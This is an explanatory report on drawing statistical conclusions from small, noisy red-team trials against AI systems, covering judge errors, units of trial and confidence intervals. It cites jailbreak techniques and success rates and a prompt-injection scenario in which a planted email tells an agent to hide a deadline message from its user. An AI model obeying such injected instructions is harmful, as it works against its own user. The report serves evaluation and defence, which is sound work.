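# How to draw conclusions from a few high-variance adversarial trials

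## What an adversarial trial is and why its results vary

An adversarial trial is a test in which a person or program tries to make an AI system do something it should not, and someone records whether the attempt worked. A trial may be a single prompt, an hour-long session or a campaign of several weeks. Developers and regulators use these trials to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, whether a fix has worked, or which of two systems resists attack better. The trials are often few and their results vary widely, so drawing sound conclusions from them requires some statistics.

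A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system to test it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Many attacks on chatbots are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon. AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a code editor, also face prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, hoping to turn it against its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition built around such attacks. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing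 email contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In the simplest model, a trial is a yes-or-no event with a fixed but unknown probability of success, usually written *p*. If *p* is 0.15, about 15 of every 100 trials succeed in the long run, but about one in five batches of ten trials contains no successes. The share of trials that succeed is the attack success rate (ASR), and it depends on what the testers count as a trial and as a success.

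The coin comparison is misleading in one way, because *p* is not a property of the system alone. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling plan. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

### Four sources of variation

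Results vary partly because attackers differ in skill, so a specialist may break into a system in an hour when a newcomer given the same hour does not. In the prompt injection competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and the top 50 people accounted for roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successes. That figure doesn't separate skill from effort, because someone who tries more often will also succeed more often. But effort doesn't explain all of the variation. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports a test in which professionals attacking an ordinary computer network made between 3 and 13 valid findings each, and the time they spent actively working did not correlate with success. Attackers also differ in speed. Among 217 active participants in the hacking contest behind *Breaking Guardrails,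 Facing Walls* (2025), 39 solved their first AI challenge in under an hour and 68 needed more than a day, though some of the slow group may have started late.

The system's replies are partly random because a language model normally picks each word by a weighted draw. The same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, it changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. Small models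 may vary more than large ones, but Dziemian and colleagues saw similar variation in frontier models. When they reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed.

Some goals are harder for attackers to achieve than others. In the competition, attackers succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that used tools such as shopping or calendar functions, and in 2.51% of attempts against coding agents. Results varied more across Larsen's requests. Requests for copyrighted text got full compliance 45.9% of the time, and their verdicts kept changing, while verdicts on self-harm requests hardly changed. A red team that happens to pick more copyright goals will report a higher success rate for the same system.

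Judges can disagree about whether the same reply counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the headline is false. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a success, while a human reader may decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. On the same 520 replies from one model, one automated classifier counted 1.9% as successes, another counted 7.7%, and a researcher who read them all counted 5.0%.

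A judge can also label the same reply differently each time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of ten replies, seven clearly harmful and three so borderline that an AI judge labels each as if by coin flip. One pass over these replies could give a success rate of 70% and the next 100%. The success rate can also depend on how ambiguous results are counted. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports an exercise in which 20 people made 82 attempts, with 52 successes, 16 failures and 14 ambiguous results. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous results count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

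These four sources matter in nearly every exercise, but there are others. For example, two exercises can get different results solely because their written instructions differ. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking program and its method fixed and varied only the instructions across 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that contained examples were associated with higher success rates, and those that defined harm were associated with lower ones.

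### Why more trials with one attacker may not help

Repeating a trial averages out only what varies between repeats. Suppose one attacker pursues the same goal a hundred times, and the same judge scores every attempt. Randomness in the system's replies and in the judge's scoring largely averages out. The attacker's skill, the difficulty of the goal and any consistent bias in the judge, such as counting jokes as successes, stay the same in every trial, so they affect the average as much as they affect a single trial.

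Suppose half of all attackers succeed in 30% of their sessions and the other half never succeed, so the average success rate is 15%. A team that hires one attacker at random and runs 600 sessions will measure either about 30% or exactly 0%, and almost never anything near the average.

The general rule, for *k* attackers chosen at random who hold *m* independent sessions each, is

variance of the measured rate = (*B* + *W*/*m*) / *k*

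where *B* is the variance of the attackers' own success rates and *W* is the average variance that chance adds to a single session. In the example *B* is 0.0225 and *W* is 0.105. The square root of the variance gives the typical error. With one attacker it is 20 percentage points after 6 sessions, 15.6 after 60 and still 15.1 after 600. With ten attackers and six sessions each, which is again 60 sessions, it falls to 6.3 points. More sessions shrink only *W*/*m*, while more attackers shrink everything inside the brackets.

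The formula also assumes that the sessions are separate. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) splits the variation in one software defender's scores, in a simulation of computer network defense, into the difficulty of the scenario and the luck of the random draw. Luck accounted for 88.9% of the variation, so rerunning the same scenarios would remove most of the noise. We can't assume the same split for human attackers, and a test with only one attacker can't show what the split is.

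### Estimates, intervals and priors

If attackers succeed in 3 of 20 sessions, the observed success rate in those sessions is 15%. That figure becomes an estimate when someone uses it as a best guess at a quantity beyond those sessions, such as the success rate in sessions that nobody has run yet. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel with medicine in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The survival rate among the patients in a study is an observation, and a claim about future patients is an inference from it.

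A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance. If many teams repeated the same exercise and each computed a 95% confidence interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Kaur works through a case from Anthropic's published documentation for Claude 2, an early model. Of 328 test prompts, 4 drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an estimate of 1.2% and a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the upper bound is about nine times the lower. The interval accounts only for chance and assumes that the prompts are independent. A biased judge or an unrepresentative set of prompts would add error that it does not include.

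A prior is what someone believed about the rate before seeing the results, written as probabilities. For example, an analyst might think that attacks on a system succeed either 10% or 30% of the time, and find the two rates equally likely. The analyst then runs one session, and the attack succeeds. A success is three times as probable at 30% as at 10%, so the odds move from even to three to one in favor of the higher rate, which now has a probability of 75%.

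In practice, analysts spread their belief over every rate from 0 to 100% and update all of it. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the updated belief. Only someone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies in this range with 95% probability, which is what most readers want to say. Two analysts with moderately different priors may still disagree after twenty trials, but they will nearly agree after thousands.

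### The ten-attacker exercise

The running example in this report is an invented exercise in which ten attackers each run six sessions against one system, and a judge marks every session as a success or a failure.

| Attacker | Sessions | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1 |
| D to J (seven people) | 42 (6 each) | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **9** |

Nine successes in 60 sessions is 15%. Someone who has to decide whether to release the system would want to know a good deal more than that:

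- How often would sessions succeed with ten new attackers, and how far from 15% could the answer be?
- Is 15% mostly a fact about the system, or mostly a fact about attacker A?
- What happens when an attacker has fifty sessions instead of six?
- Did the seven people with no success meet a strong defence, or did they run out of time?
- If attackers beat a rival system in only 4 of 60 sessions, is the rival safer?
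- Would anyone outside have heard of this exercise if attacker A had been ill that week?

### Finding a weakness and measuring how often it works

Attacker C's single success would have been enough to show, without any statistics, that someone can break this system, provided that the judge was right. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof". Red teams traditionally looked for examples of what could go wrong, and researchers have only more recently turned the results into rates and used them to compare systems.

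The same success is weak evidence about a rate. If the first session succeeds, the true success rate could be 100%, but an attack that succeeds 5% of the time would also succeed in its first session one time in twenty. Kaur's arithmetic shows how much the strength of the evidence differs between the two questions. A reproduced example of a harmful output multiplies the odds that the model can produce it at all by one divided by the test's false-alarm probability, which is a factor of 100 if false alarms occur 1% of the time. But one harmful reply among 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts, rather than once in 2,000, by only 1.54.

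The two purposes also call for different behaviour from the red team. People hunting for a weakness should follow hunches, share tricks, drop goals that look hopeless and stop when they get in. These habits all distort a success rate. To measure a rate, the team has to choose the attackers, goals, number of sessions and judge beforehand, and record failures as carefully as successes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, similarly notes that loosely briefed testers are good at discovering unexpected failures, but that nobody knows until afterwards how hard their attacks were or what they covered. The chapter also compares two 50-hour plans, one with 50 testers working an hour each and the other with 5 experts working ten hours each. The experts produce harder attacks, while the larger group covers more kinds of attack and gives anyone estimating a rate ten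 times as many attackers.

Many real exercises fall between the two. Contestants in the prompt injection competition could switch between models and scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute success rates as measures of security in real use. They put more trust in the ranking of the models, which stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. In the invented exercise, every attacker runs six sessions regardless of the results, so attacker A continues after the first win. A team that only wanted to find a weakness would have stopped the exercise at that win, because it had proved the flaw, and would not have had a usable success rate.

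## Choosing what to measure and judging each success

Before the first attack, a team that wants to report a success rate should write down what it will measure, because afterwards it could pick whichever way of counting gives the result it prefers.

### Six decisions to make before testing

1. Choose the attackers. They might be newcomers, specialists or a program, and the team should say which wider group they stand for.
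2. List the goals and say where they come from, such as a public benchmark or attacks that real users have tried.
3. Set the access. Someone with only a chat window can do less than someone who can rewrite the system's standing instructions or download the model.
4. Set the budget in sessions, hours, queries or money, along with a rule for when to stop.
5. Define success. A reply might count because it contains no refusal, because it breaks the developer's policy, or because it would help someone do harm. For an agent, success might mean that it carried out the attacker's instruction.
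6. Decide how to combine attempts. The result could be the share of all attempts that succeed, the share of goals that attackers achieve at least once in *k* attempts (ASR@k), or the share of attackers who ever succeed.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) gives most of these details for a test of flagship models that the research organisation FAR.AI ran in June and July 2026. The test used 360 goals in five areas, including biological weapons and hacking. The attacks were fixed scripts sent through each company's programming interface, so they could not adapt to the model's replies. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the goals in at least one area.

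Their results also show how much the first decision matters. The team assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a list of 67 known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same list. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks were universal (6.3%), compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). Both figures are correct, but they describe different attackers. Since all 500 expert jailbreaks came from one person, we can't tell how close another expert would come to 77%.

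### Three readings of the same sixty sessions

In the invented exercise, ten attackers ran six sessions each and succeeded nine times. There are at least three ways to report that.

| Reading | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 9 of 60, or 15% | How often does a session succeed? |
| Share of attackers | 3 of 10, or 30% | How often does an attacker get in at least once in six sessions? |
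| Any success | Yes | Can a team of ten get in at least once in 60 sessions? |

Which measure matters depends on the threat. If the developer bans each account after one session, the share of sessions that succeed is the closest guide. If attackers can keep coming back, the share of attackers who succeed is more relevant, but it needs to be reported with the number of sessions each attacker had, because some of the seven who failed might have succeeded with more. If the first attacker to succeed would post the method online, the developer may care mostly about whether anyone succeeds. The trial gives only one observation of that, from one team, even though it took 60 sessions.

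The session rate also depends on who runs the most sessions. Suppose attacker A had run 60 sessions instead of six and won them all, while everyone else's results stayed the same. The share of sessions won would rise to 63 of 114, or 55%, but the average of the ten attackers' own success rates would still be 15%. In the invented exercise the two figures match only because everyone ran six sessions. They can differ a lot in an open competition, so the team should decide beforehand whether to weight sessions or attackers equally.

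### When two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands, the quantities being estimated, be worth comparing. In medicine, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. Measurement validity requires that each success rate accurately measure its own estimand. To state the estimand of a jailbreak test, they specify what counts as success, which population of goals the test samples, what conditions the attacker works under and how attempts combine.

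Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B Chat, now a very old model. Huang and colleagues reported that their own method, which varies the settings for drawing words from the model, succeeded on 89% of goals. A rival method, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But their own method drew 392 replies for each goal, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best one for the judge. The rival method got one reply per goal. So the 89% estimates how often the best of 392 replies succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single reply does. If each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent replies would still include at least one success 98% of the time. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival method 392 tries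 as well, using the strings it produced while optimising.

They then reran the first method on Llama 2 models, with 49 replies per goal at each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many goals harder to achieve but gave others a small chance of success where they had almost none before, and a small chance can be enough to succeed once in 49 replies. Most of the apparent gain came from drawing many varied replies and counting the best.

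Repeating a request unchanged can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, at about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline of sending each request once, unchanged. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 31%, the best method scored 88% and many others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model unchanged, 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap between their result and the best method means little. But most of the 57-point gap between that method and the single-try baseline disappears when the baseline gets as many tries. These percentages are not evidence about current models, but unequal numbers of tries would distort the comparison for any model whose replies vary.

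A more recent study, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), found that the budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. It tested both on Vicuna 7B, another old model. One attack repeatedly rewords the request and succeeded on 64% of 50 goals when it could collect up to 25 replies per goal. The other wraps the request in a science-fiction story and succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both could collect up to five replies, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once and do not claim statistical significance.

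Even when two estimands match, the goals may be poor measures of safety. The 160 requests in the repetition experiment were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. A model that answers the harmless requests gets a worse safety score. Timm and colleagues guarded against this by asking two outside experts to rate each of their 180 most technical goals, and by checking how the models responded to the requests without a jailbreak.

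### What counts as one trial

The unit of trial is whatever the team counts as one independent observation. When each probe depends on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If only the hundredth probe works, the success rate is 100% per campaign but 1% per probe. If all hundred fail, the team has seen one failed campaign, and reporting 0 out of 100 would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse success-rate statistics in their own favour.

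In a fixed list of prompts, no prompt depends on the reply to another, so each prompt can be a trial if the prompts aren't variations on a few templates. Testers can still confuse prompts with replies when they sample several replies to each prompt. For the Claude 2 disclosure, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, so the scoring covered 1,640 replies. The published count of four is the number of prompts that drew a harmful response, and Kaur's confidence interval is also based on prompts.

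Users receive replies, so the rate of harmful replies is closer to what a reader would want to know. Kaur points out that nobody can calculate it from the disclosure, because Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful replies. But if one harmful reply was enough to flag a prompt, we can estimate that between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 replies were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. It would also be wrong to treat the replies as 1,640 independent trials, because Anthropic noted that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled replies, far above the average for all prompts.

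Sometimes the natural unit is the attack itself. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, write 384 attacks and then ran each one 50 times against a GPT-4o target. The 19,200 attempts therefore tested only 384 attacks. Many of the attacks almost never worked, but others worked fairly often. Running each attack once would have given about the same average success rate, but the researchers could not have told a reliable attack from a lucky one.

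The right unit depends on what would be new the next time. It is the reply for a claim about new replies to the same prompts, the prompt for a claim about new prompts, and the attacker for a claim about new attackers. The ten-attacker exercise has 60 trials for predicting how these ten people would do in further sessions, but only ten for predicting how other people would do, since sessions by the same attacker tend to turn out alike.

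### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a real success. Suppose a judge counts 5% of failed sessions as successes and detects 90% of successful ones. If all 60 sessions in the exercise had failed, this judge would still report about three successes.

Let *T* be the true success rate, *O* the rate the judge reports, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. The judge flags a share *d* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures, so on average

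*O* = *d* × *T* + *f* × (1 − *T*)

Solving for *T* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

*T* = (*O* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For an observed rate of 15%, this is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 12%. In 60 sessions, that is roughly seven true successes instead of the nine the judge counted. The judge would have caught about six of the seven and added two or three false ones.

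The correction applies to the share of sessions, but false positives distort the other two readings more, because a single flagged session is enough to count as a success in either. If the judge's errors are independent, an attacker who fails six times has a 26% chance of at least one false success, and a team that fails 60 times has a 95% chance. Attacker A's six wins out of six can't plausibly all be judge errors. But B's two successes and C's one might all be errors, in which case the share of attackers who got in would drop from 30% to 10%.

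Whether a judge overstates or understates the success rate depends on how common success is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true success rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out. For the judge in this example, that rate is one third. Below it, failures are common enough that false positives outnumber missed successes, so the reported rate is too high. Above it, the reported rate is too low.

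*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the denominator, *d* − *f*, is small, as it is for a weak judge. For example, a judge that detects 40% of successes and wrongly flags 20% of failures has a denominator of 0.2, so each percentage point of chance error in the reported rate becomes five points in the corrected one. If the reported rate is lower than *f*, the formula gives a negative number. False positives alone could then account for the result, and the sensible estimate is zero.

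A report of no successes is harder to interpret, because the formula gives zero or less whether the judge catches nearly every success or almost none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that a reader who has only a judge's 0% rate cannot put any limit on the true rate without human labels.

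The team also has to estimate *d* and *f*, usually by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a set of replies, and this adds uncertainty. If the 60 sessions are treated as independent, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a typical error of 4.6 percentage points for the uncorrected 15%. For the corrected 12%, the error is 5.4 points if the team knows the judge's error rates exactly, 5.9 if it estimated them from 100 known successes and 100 known failures, and 7.5 if it had only 20 of each. Nearly all of the extra error comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, because most sessions fail. A team that can label only a few replies should therefore label mostly failures. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

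### How accurate real judges are

The 5% in this example is realistic for a good automated judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best judge wrongly marked 5.8% of the failures as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. Mu also found that overall accuracy can hide a poor judge when successes are rare. In the second set, where 73 of 330 replies were successes, one judge's labels matched the human labels 85.5% of the time, yet more than a third of the replies it marked as successes were failures.

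Other judges mostly err in the opposite direction. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the successes. With those error rates, an observed success rate of 15% would be corrected to about 17%. This correction might not carry over to a new test, because the team deliberately balanced 400 of the 600 attempts between those the judge had flagged and those it hadn't. The error rates could be different in an ordinary mix.

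Judges' detection rates vary widely even on identical replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested several judges on 596 labelled replies. Three general chat models used as judges detected between 6% and 65% of the successes. A classifier built for the task detected 97%, but about one in six of the successes it reported was false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels on replies from four open models under attack, and finds that the judges did little better than chance. The test was hard because it included only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and probably explains much of the difference from Mu's results. But a red team most needs a judge for borderline replies. Polling several judges didn't solve the problem,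 because on some goals they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues show how such disagreement affects published success rates. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 goals per model, and scored the results in three ways: by keyword matching for refusal phrases, with a trained classifier, and with a language model that uses a written rubric to grade how specific and convincing each reply is. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which they sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times and counted a request as successful if the best reply passed.

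| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Unmodified requests, 100 tries each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation ranks best of the eight attacks by the first two methods and worst by the third. When the researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier scores translation far higher than the rubric does and the science-fiction story far lower, so strictness alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

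We can't tell from the study which judge is right, because most of the replies have no independent human labels. For the repeated requests, an informal reading put the success rate at about 42%, which is closest to the rubric's 50%. The rubric model helped generate or steer two of the eight attacks, so it wasn't a fully independent judge of those. Two of the three target models are old. These limitations don't weaken the basic finding that changing only the scoring can move a success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

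Judge errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. On one system the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the other it detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. They also cite results in which two judges ranked a pair of older models in opposite orders. The measured success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT. A team that tests several systems or attacks should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each one.

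### When people should check every success

With only nine reported successes, people should read all nine, because this takes little effort and each verdict can change the result noticeably. In larger tests, people should still read every reported success if a single one would change the decision, or if nobody has checked the judge on the kind of replies these attacks produce.

Human checks are also essential when one success in many attempts counts as achieving a goal, because each attempt is another chance for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of only 1% would wrongly count about 39.5% of goals as achieved if it scored 50 failed attempts at each, assuming independent errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that generates many variations of a prompt and keeps the best reply had the highest success rate on one small model before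 correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Human checks are also needed if the attacking program uses the judge's score to improve its prompts, since it may learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the system.

Checking the reported successes removes false positives but does not find successes the judge missed. Suppose people confirm seven of the nine reported successes. That gives 7 of 60, or 11.7%. If the judge detects 90% of real successes, dividing by 0.9 raises the estimate to 13%. To learn the detection rate, people also have to read sessions the judge marked as failures, and in the invented exercise they could read all 51.

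In a larger test, people need to read a random sample of the attempts the judge marked as failures, and finding even a few successes there can greatly change the estimated total. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 10,000 attempts as successes and people confirm all 100. If people then read a random 300 of the remaining 9,900 and find three successes, the best estimate is that the judge missed about 99, which would make the true total roughly double the reported one. That estimate would be very uncertain because it rests on only three successes.

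The readers should not know the judge's verdict or, where possible, which system produced the reply. Readers also make mistakes, so two people should label some of the replies independently. Timm and colleagues had two people label a fifth of their sample, and their agreement was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whenever the human label and the automated verdict differed, the team had the reply labelled again blind before settling on an answer. If readers still can't agree about some sessions, a team can report the success rate twice, counting the disputed sessions first as failures and then as successes.

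## Putting an interval around a few results

The 15% success rate in the ten-attacker exercise could have been several points higher or lower by chance alone. Several formulas turn a count of successes into a 95% confidence interval, and the best-known one is the least reliable when trials are few. The calculations below treat sessions as independent, but differences in the attackers' skill make the real uncertainty larger.

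### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory courses teach the interval "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors", where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error. With *s* successes in *n* trials and an estimate *e* = *s*/*n*, it is

*e* ± 1.96 × √(*e* × (1 − *e*) / *n*)

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, where 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies using it here because the average of many independent results closely follows a normal distribution.

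For 9 successes in 60 trials, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 6% to 24%, which is reasonable. For 1 success in 5, the interval runs from −15% to 55%, although a success rate can't be negative. For 0 successes in 5, the estimate is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though five failures don't prove that the attack can never work.

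Adversarial tests often end with no successes. If an attack works 5% of the time, 36% of 20-session tests will end without a success. The textbook 95% interval therefore misses the true rate in at least 36% of such tests, when it should miss in only 5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the central limit theorem for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred data points. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), or 80,000 tests in all, and they repeated the experiment five times. Because they knew the true rate behind each simulated test, they could measure the coverage of each kind of interval, which is the share of tests in which the interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 trials, the 95% textbook interval had only 92.5%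 coverage.

Some of the shortfall comes from tests that end in all failures or all successes, which get an interval of zero width. When every true rate is equally likely, so is every number of successes from 0 to *n*, and 2 out of every *n* + 1 tests end this way. That is 50% of tests with 3 trials, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that redraws results at random from those observed, also did badly. If a test produced only failures, redrawing from it can produce only failures.

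Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval works well when its assumptions hold, and they don't object to it for tests with thousands of trials. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute, do no worse in large tests, and save the analyst from having to decide whether *n* is large enough. That decision is difficult because it also depends on how rare success is. For the 4 flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 disclosure, the textbook interval is 0.03% to 2.4%, while Kaur's exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. A common rule of thumb is to use the textbook interval only when there are at least ten successes and ten failures, and the ten-attacker exercise has only nine successes.

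The simulation drew its true rates from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian interval uses as its prior, which may have favoured that interval. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by rerunning the simulation with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small tests, but their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the textbook interval.

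### Three better intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. If *s* successes are observed, the upper limit is the true rate at which *s* or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which *s* or more would have a probability of 2.5%. With no successes the lower limit is 0%, and with no failures the upper limit is 100%. If the trials are independent and share one success probability, the interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee usually makes the interval wider than necessary.

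The Wilson interval, from 1927, still uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. The textbook method uses the standard error at the estimated rate, which is why it breaks down at zero. Wilson's method tries each possible true rate in turn and keeps it if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of that rate's own standard errors. With *z* = 1.96, the solution is

(*e* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*e* × (1 − *e*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

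The centre of this interval is roughly the rate we would get after adding two successes and two failures to the data. The interval never has zero width and always stays between 0% and 100%. It makes the same assumptions as Clopper-Pearson and is usually narrower, but its coverage is close to 95% only on average.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, and a beta distribution is a convenient one. It is a curve over rates from 0 to 100%, with two settings, *a* and *b*, that act like counts of imaginary earlier successes and failures. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the updated belief is another beta distribution, with settings *a* + *s* and *b* + *n* − *s*. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves a 95% credible interval. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 gives the flat prior, under which every rate is equally likely before any trials.

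| Method | 9 of 60 | 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 6.0% to 24.0% | −15.1% to 55.1% |
| Wilson | 8.1% to 26.1% | 3.6% to 62.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7.1% to 26.6% | 0.5% to 71.6% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 8.2% to 26.2% | 4.3% to 64.1% |

The three better methods almost agree with 60 sessions and differ by several points with five, but the ranges from five sessions are so wide that the choice of method hardly matters. Real tests can be nearly this small. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The Wilson interval for that result is 11% to 60%.

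Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, and either is a good default. However, Wilson's coverage can fall well below 95% when the true rate is low. Suppose the true rate is just under 3.6% and each test has five sessions. A single success puts the lower limit at 3.6%, so the interval misses the true rate whenever at least one session succeeds, which happens in 17% of tests. A team that needs guaranteed coverage, for example because a regulator will rely on the limit, should use Clopper-Pearson, even though its interval is wider.

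### How much the prior matters

Suppose three analysts see the same results. One uses the flat prior. Another trusts the system's defences and starts with a prior equivalent to 1 success in 20 imaginary sessions (*a* = 1, *b* = 19). The third expects attackers to do well and starts with a prior equivalent to 10 successes in 20 (*a* = 10, *b* = 10). The table shows the average of each analyst's updated belief, with the 95% credible interval in brackets.

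| Prior | After 1 of 5 | After 9 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 29% (4% to 64%) | 16% (8% to 26%) |
| Trusts the defences | 8% (1% to 21%) | 13% (6% to 21%) |
| Expects attackers to win | 44% (26% to 63%) | 24% (15% to 34%) |

After five sessions, the second and third analysts' estimates are 36 percentage points apart, and their intervals don't overlap. Both estimates mostly reflect the priors, because each prior counts as 20 imaginary sessions and the test has added only five real ones. The second analyst's interval was 0.1% to 18% before the test began. After 60 sessions, the estimates are 11 points apart and the intervals overlap, but the gap could still change a decision about release.

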